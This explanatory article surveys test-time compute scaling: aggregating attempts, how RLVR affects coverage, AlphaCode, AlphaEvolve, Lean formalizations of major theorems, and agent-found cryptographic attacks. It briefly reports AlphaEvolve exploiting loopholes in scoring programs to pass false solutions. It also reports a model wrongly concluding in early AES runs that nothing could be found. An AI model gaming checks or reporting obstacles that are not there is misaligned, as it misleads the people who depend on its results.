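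### Writing a new answer from several attempts

A hybrid method can sample independent attempts, then have the model read several of them and write a new solution. Unlike selection, which can only return one of the existing answers, this can succeed even when every attempt ended in a wrong answer, because the new solution can combine correct parts of different attempts.

Suppose a problem has two halves, and each attempt gets each half right 30% of the time, independently. A complete attempt is correct 9% of the time, and four attempts include a correct one 31% of the time. The chance that each half is correct in at least one of the four is higher, at (1 − 0.7⁴)², or 58%. A model that always recognized the correct halves and combined them could solve nearly twice as many such problems as a perfect verifier choosing among complete attempts. If it couldn't recognize them and copied each half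 from a random attempt, it would be right 9% of the time, the same as with one attempt.

*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) repeats this process over several rounds. In its largest test, the model wrote 16 solutions. For each solution in the next round, it read four random ones from the current pool and wrote an improved version. After ten rounds, the system submitted one of the final 16 at random. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, from 37.8% to 59.3%. The system used no separate verifier, so the gain had to come from the rewriting.

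Reading even two solutions at a time worked much better than revising one. When revising, the model sees only its own earlier work and has nothing to compare it with. Pool size also matters, because a small pool soon fills with copies of the same reasoning, while a good idea takes more rounds to spread through a large one.

When a model writes a new solution from earlier attempts, part of the benefit may be what a majority vote would give with less compute. If most attempts share a wrong answer and the model relies on their agreement, the new solution will repeat it. *Learning to Refine* (2025) therefore compares rewriting with a vote over the same attempts instead of with a single attempt. The clearest test uses problems where every original attempt was wrong, because a correct new answer can't have been selected from them.

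Rewriting can also spread a rare mistake. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) used recursive aggregation with GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems. The model occasionally tried to call a tool instead of writing the requested program. When later rounds included these responses in the input, the model made the same mistake more often. Scoring the pool after each round and passing on only the better half limited this, and larger pools then became more useful. But scoring again requires a reliable verifier.

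*ODSA* (2026) gives a separate language model control of the process. At each step, this model can request a new attempt in a direction it specifies, combine existing solutions, or submit one as final to be checked. The system can therefore return to independent sampling when the existing solutions become too similar.

### Why long runs get stuck

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, studied how often sequential methods stop producing new ideas. They grouped similar answers and looked for attractors, which are groups that a run rarely leaves after entering. They tested three models on mathematics and game problems with three methods: critique and revision, repeated summarizing, and recursive aggregation.

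On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds. The rates were 61–89% for recursive aggregation and 23–73% for the other two methods. But four rounds produced 48 answers with aggregation and only four with the other methods, so this isn't a comparison at equal compute.

Settling on one answer is harmless if the answer is correct. Rance and colleagues estimated how often it was not by comparing pairs of runs on the same question. In 15.4% of the pairs where both runs ended in an attractor, one run was stuck on wrong answers while the other had found a correct one, so at least 7.7% of final attractors (half of 15.4%) were avoidable mistakes. About three quarters of runs ended in an attractor, so escaping the avoidable mistakes would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

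Their remedy is to switch between two language models during the run, since one model may move on from an answer that the other is stuck on. This reduced the share of runs that got stuck early by 21.2 points and raised the accuracy of recursive aggregation by at least 2.2 points. Coverage was 3.3 points higher than with the same number of independent attempts. The second model also has its own knowledge and methods, so some of the gain may come from those rather than from getting unstuck.

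## Does training move the limit or only make sampling more efficient?

A system that samples and checks answers must repeat that work for every question. Training the generator on its own checked attempts can make the gains from this work permanent, much as AlphaGo Zero's training on its own searches did. This training clearly makes correct answers more frequent. Researchers disagree about whether a trained model can also solve problems that the original would not have solved in any realistic number of attempts.

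### Turning checked samples into training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and a verifier marks each attempt right (1) or wrong (0). Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The process then repeats with the updated model.

GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each attempt's mark with the average for that problem. In the simplest version, if two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

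*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate when training saves more attempts than it uses. Training Qwen2.5-7B took 1,000 updates with 2,048 attempts each, or about two million attempts in total. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, success with one attempt rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. The original model's coverage with four attempts was only 22.4%, so training saves at least three attempts per question. At that rate, it makes up for the two million training attempts within about 700,000 questions, not counting the compute for the updates themselves.

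The original model would also need a perfect verifier to turn its four attempts into 22.4% accuracy, while the trained model needs no verifier when it answers because its attempts were checked during training, on problems with known answers. The gain can carry over to new problems. When Decugis and colleagues trained a model to fix software issues, its success rate rose from 44% to 74% on the training issues and from 44% to 77% on issues it had never seen.

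### How a verifier's errors get into the model

The verifier described earlier accepts 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. If it is used to train a model on problems where 1% of the model's attempts are initially correct, and after each round the model reproduces exactly the mix of attempts the verifier accepted, the result depends on whether the verifier's errors are random or repeat themselves.

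| Training rounds | Correct attempts, random errors | Correct attempts, repeated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 78% | 16% |
| 3 | 99% | 16% |

If the verifier's errors are random, each round multiplies the odds of a correct attempt by 19. If it repeats the same errors, the first round leaves only attempts that it always accepts, so later rounds change nothing. The verifier then accepts everything the model writes, although 84% of it is wrong, so using it to select among new samples can't help.

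Venkatkrishna and colleagues cite evidence that language-model verifiers fail on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading text, which can corrupt the model they train. They also cite a finding that some models improve even when trained with random rewards, so a better score after training is weak evidence that the verifier was good.

### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models. For mathematics, they measured coverage on six benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested models trained to write programs and to answer questions about images.

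The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell.

An invented pair of problems shows how both can happen at once.

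| | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solve rate, problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Solve rate, problem B | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average success, one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average coverage, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 51% |

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' high coverage. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K questions it rarely got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the questions. Changing the training algorithm made little difference. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy on new problems stayed 43 to 44 points below the base model's coverage with 256 attempts.

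One study concludes that training raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. On AIME 2024, a base model solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, but that test covered only two problems.

### Does the crossover survive a stricter test?

Yue and colleagues' paper was runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, and many later studies treated the crossing curves as established fact. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, checked whether the crossings could be due to chance. Coverage at 100 attempts and at 101 comes from nearly the same data, so a run of points where the difference between the curves is below zero is much weaker evidence of a real crossing than it looks.

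Yang retested four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems. All four fell behind their base models between 25 and 74 attempts. Only one of these crossovers was statistically significant, and only narrowly. It was no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The other crossovers may still be real, because 1,000 problems are often too few to detect the loss. For one model in the study, detecting it reliably would have taken about 8,000.

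The limit on answer length also matters, because an attempt that runs out of space counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the base model of DeepScaleR-1.5B ran out of space in 31% of attempts and the trained model in 12%. The two models' curves did not cross within 64 attempts at that limit, but they did at 32,000 tokens, and that crossover passed the test.

Yang then ran a cleaner comparison, using 1,060 competition problems absent from DeepScaleR's training data, a limit of 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts per problem. In the table, a lost problem is one that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. The last column is derived from the two before it.

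| Trained model | Change, one attempt | Change, 128 attempts | Problems lost | Problems gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | 22 | 21 |

Of the four models, only the two small ones show a real crossover. Some of the losses and gains must be luck, since a model can easily fail 128 times in a row on a problem it rarely solves. But when Yang gave ProRL thousands more attempts at 22 problems it had lost in an earlier test, it still never solved 13 of them.

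### Which problems get lost, and why

On the lost problems, the trained models usually settle on one wrong answer. It accounts for 51–58% of the attempts by the two small models, so a majority vote over many attempts would also choose it. Over 99% of the attempts end normally with an answer in the right format, so neither the length limit nor formatting explains the failures. Even when Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some problems it had lost in the earlier test, it got the right answer only 17% of the time.

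Zhou traces the losses to problems the model rarely solves. If the solve rate is 1%, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same parameters and make the model more sure of its usual answers. The rare correct solution can disappear before training samples it often enough to reinforce it. With unlimited samples this wouldn't happen, because the ideal update raises every nonzero solve rate.

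Zhou's remedy first draws eight attempts at each problem from the frozen base model. If none is correct, training leaves out the rewards on that problem and penalizes the model for drifting from the base model. This protected about 70% of the problems and added only 1% to the number of attempts. The table shows coverage on Omni-MATH, averaged over three training runs for each trained model.

| Attempts | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with protection |
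| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

Ordinary GRPO's loss at 256 attempts is tiny, about as large as the variation between runs. Zhou's stronger evidence is a count of problems that the base model solved less than 10% of the time but would probably solve within 256 attempts. Ordinary GRPO lost 654 of these problems, and the protected version lost 91. However, the paper's appendix reports only 201 and 73 losses across problems of every difficulty. If both counts cover the same problem set, the total can't be smaller than the count for hard problems alone. Protection reduces the losses in both counts, but the size of the losses is uncertain.

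In a single run, stopping after 300 updates instead of 1,000 gave the same one-attempt accuracy and slightly higher coverage (70.2% versus 68.4%). Stopping early also takes less compute, so it is worth trying first.

A low initial solve rate can't fully explain why a model stops solving some problems after training. Yang describes two AIME problems that the base model solved equally often, 14 times in 128. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang suggests that a problem is at risk of being lost if the base model's errors already concentrate on one wrong answer, because training can amplify that answer too.

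### Rewarding rare successes

If training neglects hard problems, developers can give them more weight. Decugis and colleagues show that the simple version of GRPO weights a problem with solve rate p by p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. Several other methods move that peak:

- Training on coverage with k attempts moves it to 1/(k + 1), or 11% for k = 8.
- MaxRL divides the weight by p, leaving 1 − p, so the hardest problems that the model ever solves count most.
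- Decugis and colleagues' own weight, p(1 − p)^α, peaks at 1/(1 + α), or 33% for α = 2.

The effect of training the weights can be modeled through each problem's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the solve rate. Training multiplies the log-odds by a factor ν and adds a constant Λ, with some random scatter. For small p, the new solve rate is then about e^Λ × p^ν. Solve rates on hard problems all change by the same factor if ν is 1, but if ν is above 1, the rates on the hardest problems rise less or even fall. With the fitted value of ν = 1.23 and, for illustration, Λ = 2, a solve rate of 1% rises to 2.6%, but any rate below about one in 6,000 falls.

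On SWE-bench Verified, training with the simple version of GRPO lowered the exponent of the coverage power law from 0.39 to 0.34, so halving the miss rate takes 7.7 times as many attempts instead of 5.9. The exponent was 0.37 with MaxRL and stayed at 0.39 with the α = 2 weight. The flattening therefore depends partly on how training weights the problems, and reinforcement learning can avoid it. But too much weight on hard problems makes training noisy, because most of the signal then comes from their few successes. On programming-contest problems, weights that peaked at solve rates of 25–40% gave the best coverage with 100 attempts.

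Yang disputes that hard problems as a group fall behind. A single curve fitted to Yang's data also gives a ν above 1, but ν drops below 1 once the statistical model allows equally hard problems to respond differently. On average, hard problems gain, and the 2–3% that get stuck on a wrong answer cause the whole loss. Decugis and colleagues also allow for scatter, but they studied a much larger AI model on a different kind of task, so both accounts could be correct for their own data. Their account suggests changing the weights for all hard problems, while Yang's suggests finding the few that are at risk.

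### Evidence of new reach

Neither a higher success rate on one attempt nor preserving the base model's coverage shows that training lets a model solve new problems. Zhou doesn't claim to show this, since protection added almost nothing on problems outside the base model's reach. Better evidence comes from tasks that the base model fails on every attempt.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a set of problems from Manufactoria, an old puzzle game about sorting robots. They invented a new programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in training. Qwen3-4B solved none of the problems in one family, with 128 attempts at each. If that result covers all 100 test problems, the model's average chance of solving a problem on a single attempt was very probably below one in 4,000.

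Ordinary pass/fail training failed because every attempt in every group was wrong. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. Partial credit alone soon stopped helping, and almost no programs were fully correct. When they switched back to pass/fail rewards, the success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 more updates before jumping to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

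Even if the original solve rate was slightly above zero, sampling could not have produced this result with any ordinary number of attempts. The new skill also had limits. In tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes mixing in easier versions of the task as another way past all-wrong groups. The model learned useful steps on those versions, such as following a branch to its end and then backtracking, and then solved a version on which the base model had earned no reward.

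The case for simply training longer is weaker. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a long training run by the chip company Nvidia, as evidence that training can extend what a model can solve, because it improved on letter puzzles that its base model handled poorly. In Yang's test on competition mathematics, however, the ProRL model lost the ability to solve three times as many problems as it newly solved. Nvidia acknowledges that longer training reaches a plateau. Its follow-up, BroRL, makes more attempts per problem, and Nvidia reports that it generates samples twice as fast and raises accuracy with shorter answers. These efficiency gains are little evidence that the model can solve new problems.

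Training a model on solutions from an outside source can also increase the number of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. Yang compared GRPO with training to imitate reference solutions, starting from the same 1.5B model and measuring up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems by the end, although only one of these crossovers passed the test. The imitation-trained version stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems by the end. With one attempt, though, GRPO improved on the base model by about twice as much as imitation did.

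### Should a model copy solutions or learn from a verifier?

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that learning from a verifier can beat copying expert solutions, by a margin that grows with answer length.

In their setting, a model may write up to H tokens and earns one point for every token from the moment it reaches the correct solution, so both accuracy and speed count. One method copies n expert solutions, while a verifier-based method learns from n of the model's own attempts, each with a score. Ignoring constants and logarithms, copying falls short of the best expert by at least H/√n points in the worst case, and the verifier-based method falls short by at most H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the first bound grows as √H and the second stays constant. With H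 = n = 10,000, the bounds are 100 points and 1 point.

Copying correct solutions works poorly because they vary so much. Some are direct, and others reach the answer only after several dead ends. A model trained to imitate them all must also learn the dead ends, and nothing in the data marks them as worse. Scores show which attempts did well, so training can focus on those.

The proof depends on three main assumptions:

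- The base model's solutions differ widely in how quickly they reach the answer.
- On every problem, the base model has a reasonable chance of an attempt that scores clearly above its own average.
- The expert's solutions are not too different from what the base model might write.

The third assumption explains most of the apparent conflict with Yue and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 was a useful teacher because it wrote solutions the small model would hardly ever have found, and the theorem excludes such a teacher. The second assumption fails on problems the base model never solves, and pass/fail training stalls on those problems too. The theorem therefore concerns better use of abilities the model already has.

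Setlur and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory within those limits. In one, a small language model had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens, and reinforcement learning's lead over copying grew as they increased both the answer length and the amount of data. In another, best-of-N search with a verifier beat S1, a 32B model trained only on copied reasoning, at every compute budget they tested.

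### Training on a single problem

A system can also train while it is answering, on the one problem it has to solve. The parameters change only for that problem, so each question needs its own training.

With an exact checker and pass/fail rewards, GRPO can't help find a first solution, because the model learns nothing until an attempt succeeds, and by then the problem is solved. Training needs another signal, such as partial credit, a score that can keep improving (a program's speed, for example), or practice on easier variants of the problem. Sun and colleagues' recipe used partial credit, and mixing in easier tasks provides the practice.

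Training can take a great many attempts. Sun and colleagues made 768 attempts per update, with roughly 100 updates of warm-up and 450 more before the jump, for a total of about 420,000. That is reasonable for a whole family of problems, which the model can afterwards solve in one attempt each. If training on a single problem took as many, plain sampling would need fewer attempts at any solve rate above about one in 90,000, because 420,000 attempts would then find a solution at least 99% of the time.

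## Where has very large inference compute kept paying off?

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for a single contest problem, and its success rate was still rising at that limit. Several later projects have used a great deal of compute in other ways. Some used the score of each attempt to guide the next, while others divided a long proof into thousands of small theorems that a computer could check one at a time.

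### A million programs for one problem

A programming contest gives each problem a description and a few example tests, then judges submissions with hidden tests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, limited their system to ten submissions per problem. It worked in three steps:

1. The generator wrote up to a million programs. To make them differ, it wrote half in Python and half in C++, and the prompts included random topic tags and difficulty ratings.
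2. The system ran every program on the example tests and discarded the failures, about 99% of the total. On about a tenth of the problems, no program passed.
3. Thousands of programs could remain, so a second model invented new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest.

The third step works like a majority vote on behavior, except that it selects ten programs instead of one. Correct programs tend to behave alike, while wrong ones fail in different ways. The table shows the share of problems solved with ten submissions for models with 9 and 41 billion parameters.

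| Programs per problem | 9B model | 41B model | 41B model with grouping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 22.6% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 30.1% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

With grouping, going from 1,000 to 10,000 programs per problem added 5.2 points, going to 100,000 added another 5.6, and going to a million added another 2.4. Grouping with 100,000 programs did as well as a million programs without it, so on these problems better selection helped about as much as sampling ten times as many programs. The larger model also gained more from extra samples. It tied with the smaller one at 1,000 programs and led by 1.7 points at a million.

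Li and colleagues could draw this many samples only because they had designed the model for fast sampling. A version with about a billion parameters wrote 4.74 programs per second on one of Google's AI chips, compared with 0.37 using standard attention. At those rates, a million programs take one chip about 59 hours rather than about a month. The 41B model is slower still. Li and colleagues conclude that raising the success rate this way soon takes a prohibitive amount of compute.

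AlphaCode ranked near the middle of the field on average in simulated entries to ten real contests. It used test results only to choose which programs to submit, so the millionth program it wrote was no more likely to be correct than the first.

### Using scores to write the next attempt

AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, keeps a collection of programs with their scores. A language model reads some of the higher-scoring programs and writes modified versions. A scoring program runs these, and the best join the collection. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In most, the goal was to find an object, such as an arrangement of points, that does as well as possible on a numerical measure.

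AlphaEvolve usually wrote programs that searched for such an object. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. A call to a language model takes a lot of compute, but the program it writes can try millions of objects with little compute, so ordinary code does most of the sampling.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. FunSearch already based new programs on earlier ones, so feedback alone doesn't explain the difference. AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models, gives them more information and lets them rewrite whole files instead of a single function.

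Georgiev and colleagues report every problem they tried, including failures. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several cases and fell short on others. They also varied parts of the system separately on one problem that was quick to score:

- **Parallel searches.** Runs with 20 parallel threads beat the best published result much sooner than runs with two, but needed more calls to the language model in total. Parallel search saved time and cost more money.
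- **Choice of model.** A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. It was therefore roughly 7 to 15 times cheaper overall, and beat the published result for a few dollars.

The cheap model's advantage didn't carry over to the harder problem of making Nikodym sets as small as possible, where it never found the most elaborate constructions. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite geometry, chosen so that every point of the geometry lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set.

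The Nikodym problem also shows how much a hint can matter. In a plane with q² points, where q is a perfect square, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out on the order of q ln q points. Georgiev and colleagues then ran it again and mentioned that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, a hint nobody could give on an open problem. It immediately found sets of roughly that kind and eventually matched the known result. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out about a million points instead of 94,000.

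The design of the scoring program also mattered. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting touching pairs gives a near miss the same score as a hopeless arrangement, and a score based on distances led to faster progress. Scoring programs also had loopholes. Some checked a condition, such as a function never being negative, at only a limited number of points, and AlphaEvolve found false solutions that exploited this.

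Compute figures leave out the work people do to set up a problem. Setup took up to a few hours on average, but results were much better when an expert in the problem wrote the instructions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months on the goals and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The search method can matter even at a fixed budget. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that, with matched settings and budgets, beat two other open systems on six of nine problems. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, but without matched budgets.

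For proofs, the feedback can come from Lean. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, builds a proof step by step and uses Lean's response to each step to guide its search. Together with a geometry system, it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Georgiev and colleagues combined AlphaProof with AlphaEvolve on a problem about small sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, Google's reasoning system Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof to formalize, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

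### Long proofs made of small ones

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. They used about 6 billion output tokens and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500.

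That comes to about 200,000 tokens per theorem. If AlphaCode's programs averaged 200 tokens, a million of them would take a thousand times as many tokens for one contest problem. The Fermat project was huge because it had so many theorems to prove, and it didn't need an enormous number of attempts at each. Lean's exact check also kept errors from compounding. Later proofs could rely on any theorem Lean had accepted, so the compute grew roughly with the number of theorems.

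A badly translated intermediate theorem could waste work but couldn't make the final result false, because only the final statement and the definitions it uses had to be right. A separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's main community library.

Even with exact checking, the first attempts failed. The agents lost track of what they had already done and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that records how the theorems depend on one another, so agents could see what to prove next. This suggests that poor coordination held back the earlier attempts more than a lack of compute did, though it wasn't a controlled comparison.

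The agents also had an existing argument to follow, since they based their proof on a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician funded to do the same work sees the result as evidence of what formalization can now do, not as new mathematics. Anthropic makes the same distinction and contrasts the project with AI work on the Riemann hypothesis that did produce new mathematics.

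The second large formalization, of the classification of finite simple groups, also started from published work. The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents received an initial blueprint of the argument.

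Following that blueprint wasn't always enough. Axiom lists 34 notable places where the proof had to depart from the published record, the most serious involving the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different argument. An exact checker is useful here because it rejects a faulty step that human readers had accepted.

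### Attacks that a computer can run

Cryptography has a similar check, because recovering a secret key proves that an attack works. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in model usage.

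The agents read earlier research, proposed ideas and tested them with calculations. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography gave occasional advice, mostly on organizing the work.

For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to be as secure as the designers intended. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack extends well-known tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues similarly say that AlphaEvolve did best where the right combination of standard ideas existed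 but nobody had spent the time to find it.

### When checking takes longer than finding

The same model also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. The attack works on seven rounds of scrambling, whereas full AES-128 uses 10. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack, but nobody can run it because it requires encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

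People therefore had to check the reasoning. The model developed the attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Model usage again cost roughly $100,000, not counting the several hundred hours researchers spent learning the subject, checking the result and writing the paper.

Checking an attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, was easy again because the researchers could pick a random key and see whether the program recovered it. Anthropic says its cryptography team had spent most of the preceding months checking results. Running more agents would have lengthened the queue of attacks to check.

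In biology, the check is often a laboratory experiment. In OpenAI's November 2026 tests of AI-generated proteins, about 11% of the designs bound their targets. If each design independently had that chance of binding, a laboratory would have to test nine on average to find one that binds, and 20 for a 90% chance of finding at least one. A model can produce 20 more designs quickly, but each test takes laboratory time and materials. A computer model could screen the designs first, but it would be an imperfect verifier with its own precision ceiling.

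*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, but they fit the idea that generating hypotheses faster moves the bottleneck to testing them.

### What the success stories leave out

Li and colleagues report results on whole sets of problems, and Georgiev and colleagues list their failures. The 2026 projects are mostly single successes that the developers chose to publish. Anthropic describes the HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it had found by then. Its attacks on three other targets, the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, were less than ten times faster than earlier ones.

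Published costs can therefore be misleading when they leave out failed attempts. Suppose a company spends $100,000 on each of 50 open problems and solves two. Each success appears to cost $100,000, but the company has spent $2.5 million per solved problem. The attack on HAWK is real however many other attempts failed, but readers can't tell from its cost how likely another $100,000 is to solve a different problem.

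It is also hard to tell which part of a system produced a success. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic later repeated the Fermat proof with a larger team of agents.

| | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Internal model, similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
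| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Shared database and code repository |
| Help from people | Occasional instructions | A list of 60 statements to prove, no steering during the run |
| Proved theorems supplied from the first run | None | 47 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

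The second run was about nine times faster and used a third of the tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the output would have cost about $80,000, not including the input.

More agents probably explain much of the gain in speed, but they don't explain why the run needed fewer tokens. The better model, the 47 theorems and the list of statements could each have contributed. Measuring each one's effect would require changing them one at a time, for example by giving the older model the same theorems and tools.

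The larger team also needed different hardware. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Barry Zhang and colleagues solved this by giving each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine.

The AES project allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because the same model failed in its first runs. It ended those runs by saying that the cipher was too well studied for there to be anything easy to find. The researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas and soon found some that helped against a six-round version of the cipher. The researcher next suggested trying seven rounds and sent three more short messages urging it to keep looking for something new. The main idea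 behind the attack came three days later. With the original instructions, a larger budget might only have produced more reports that there was nothing to find.
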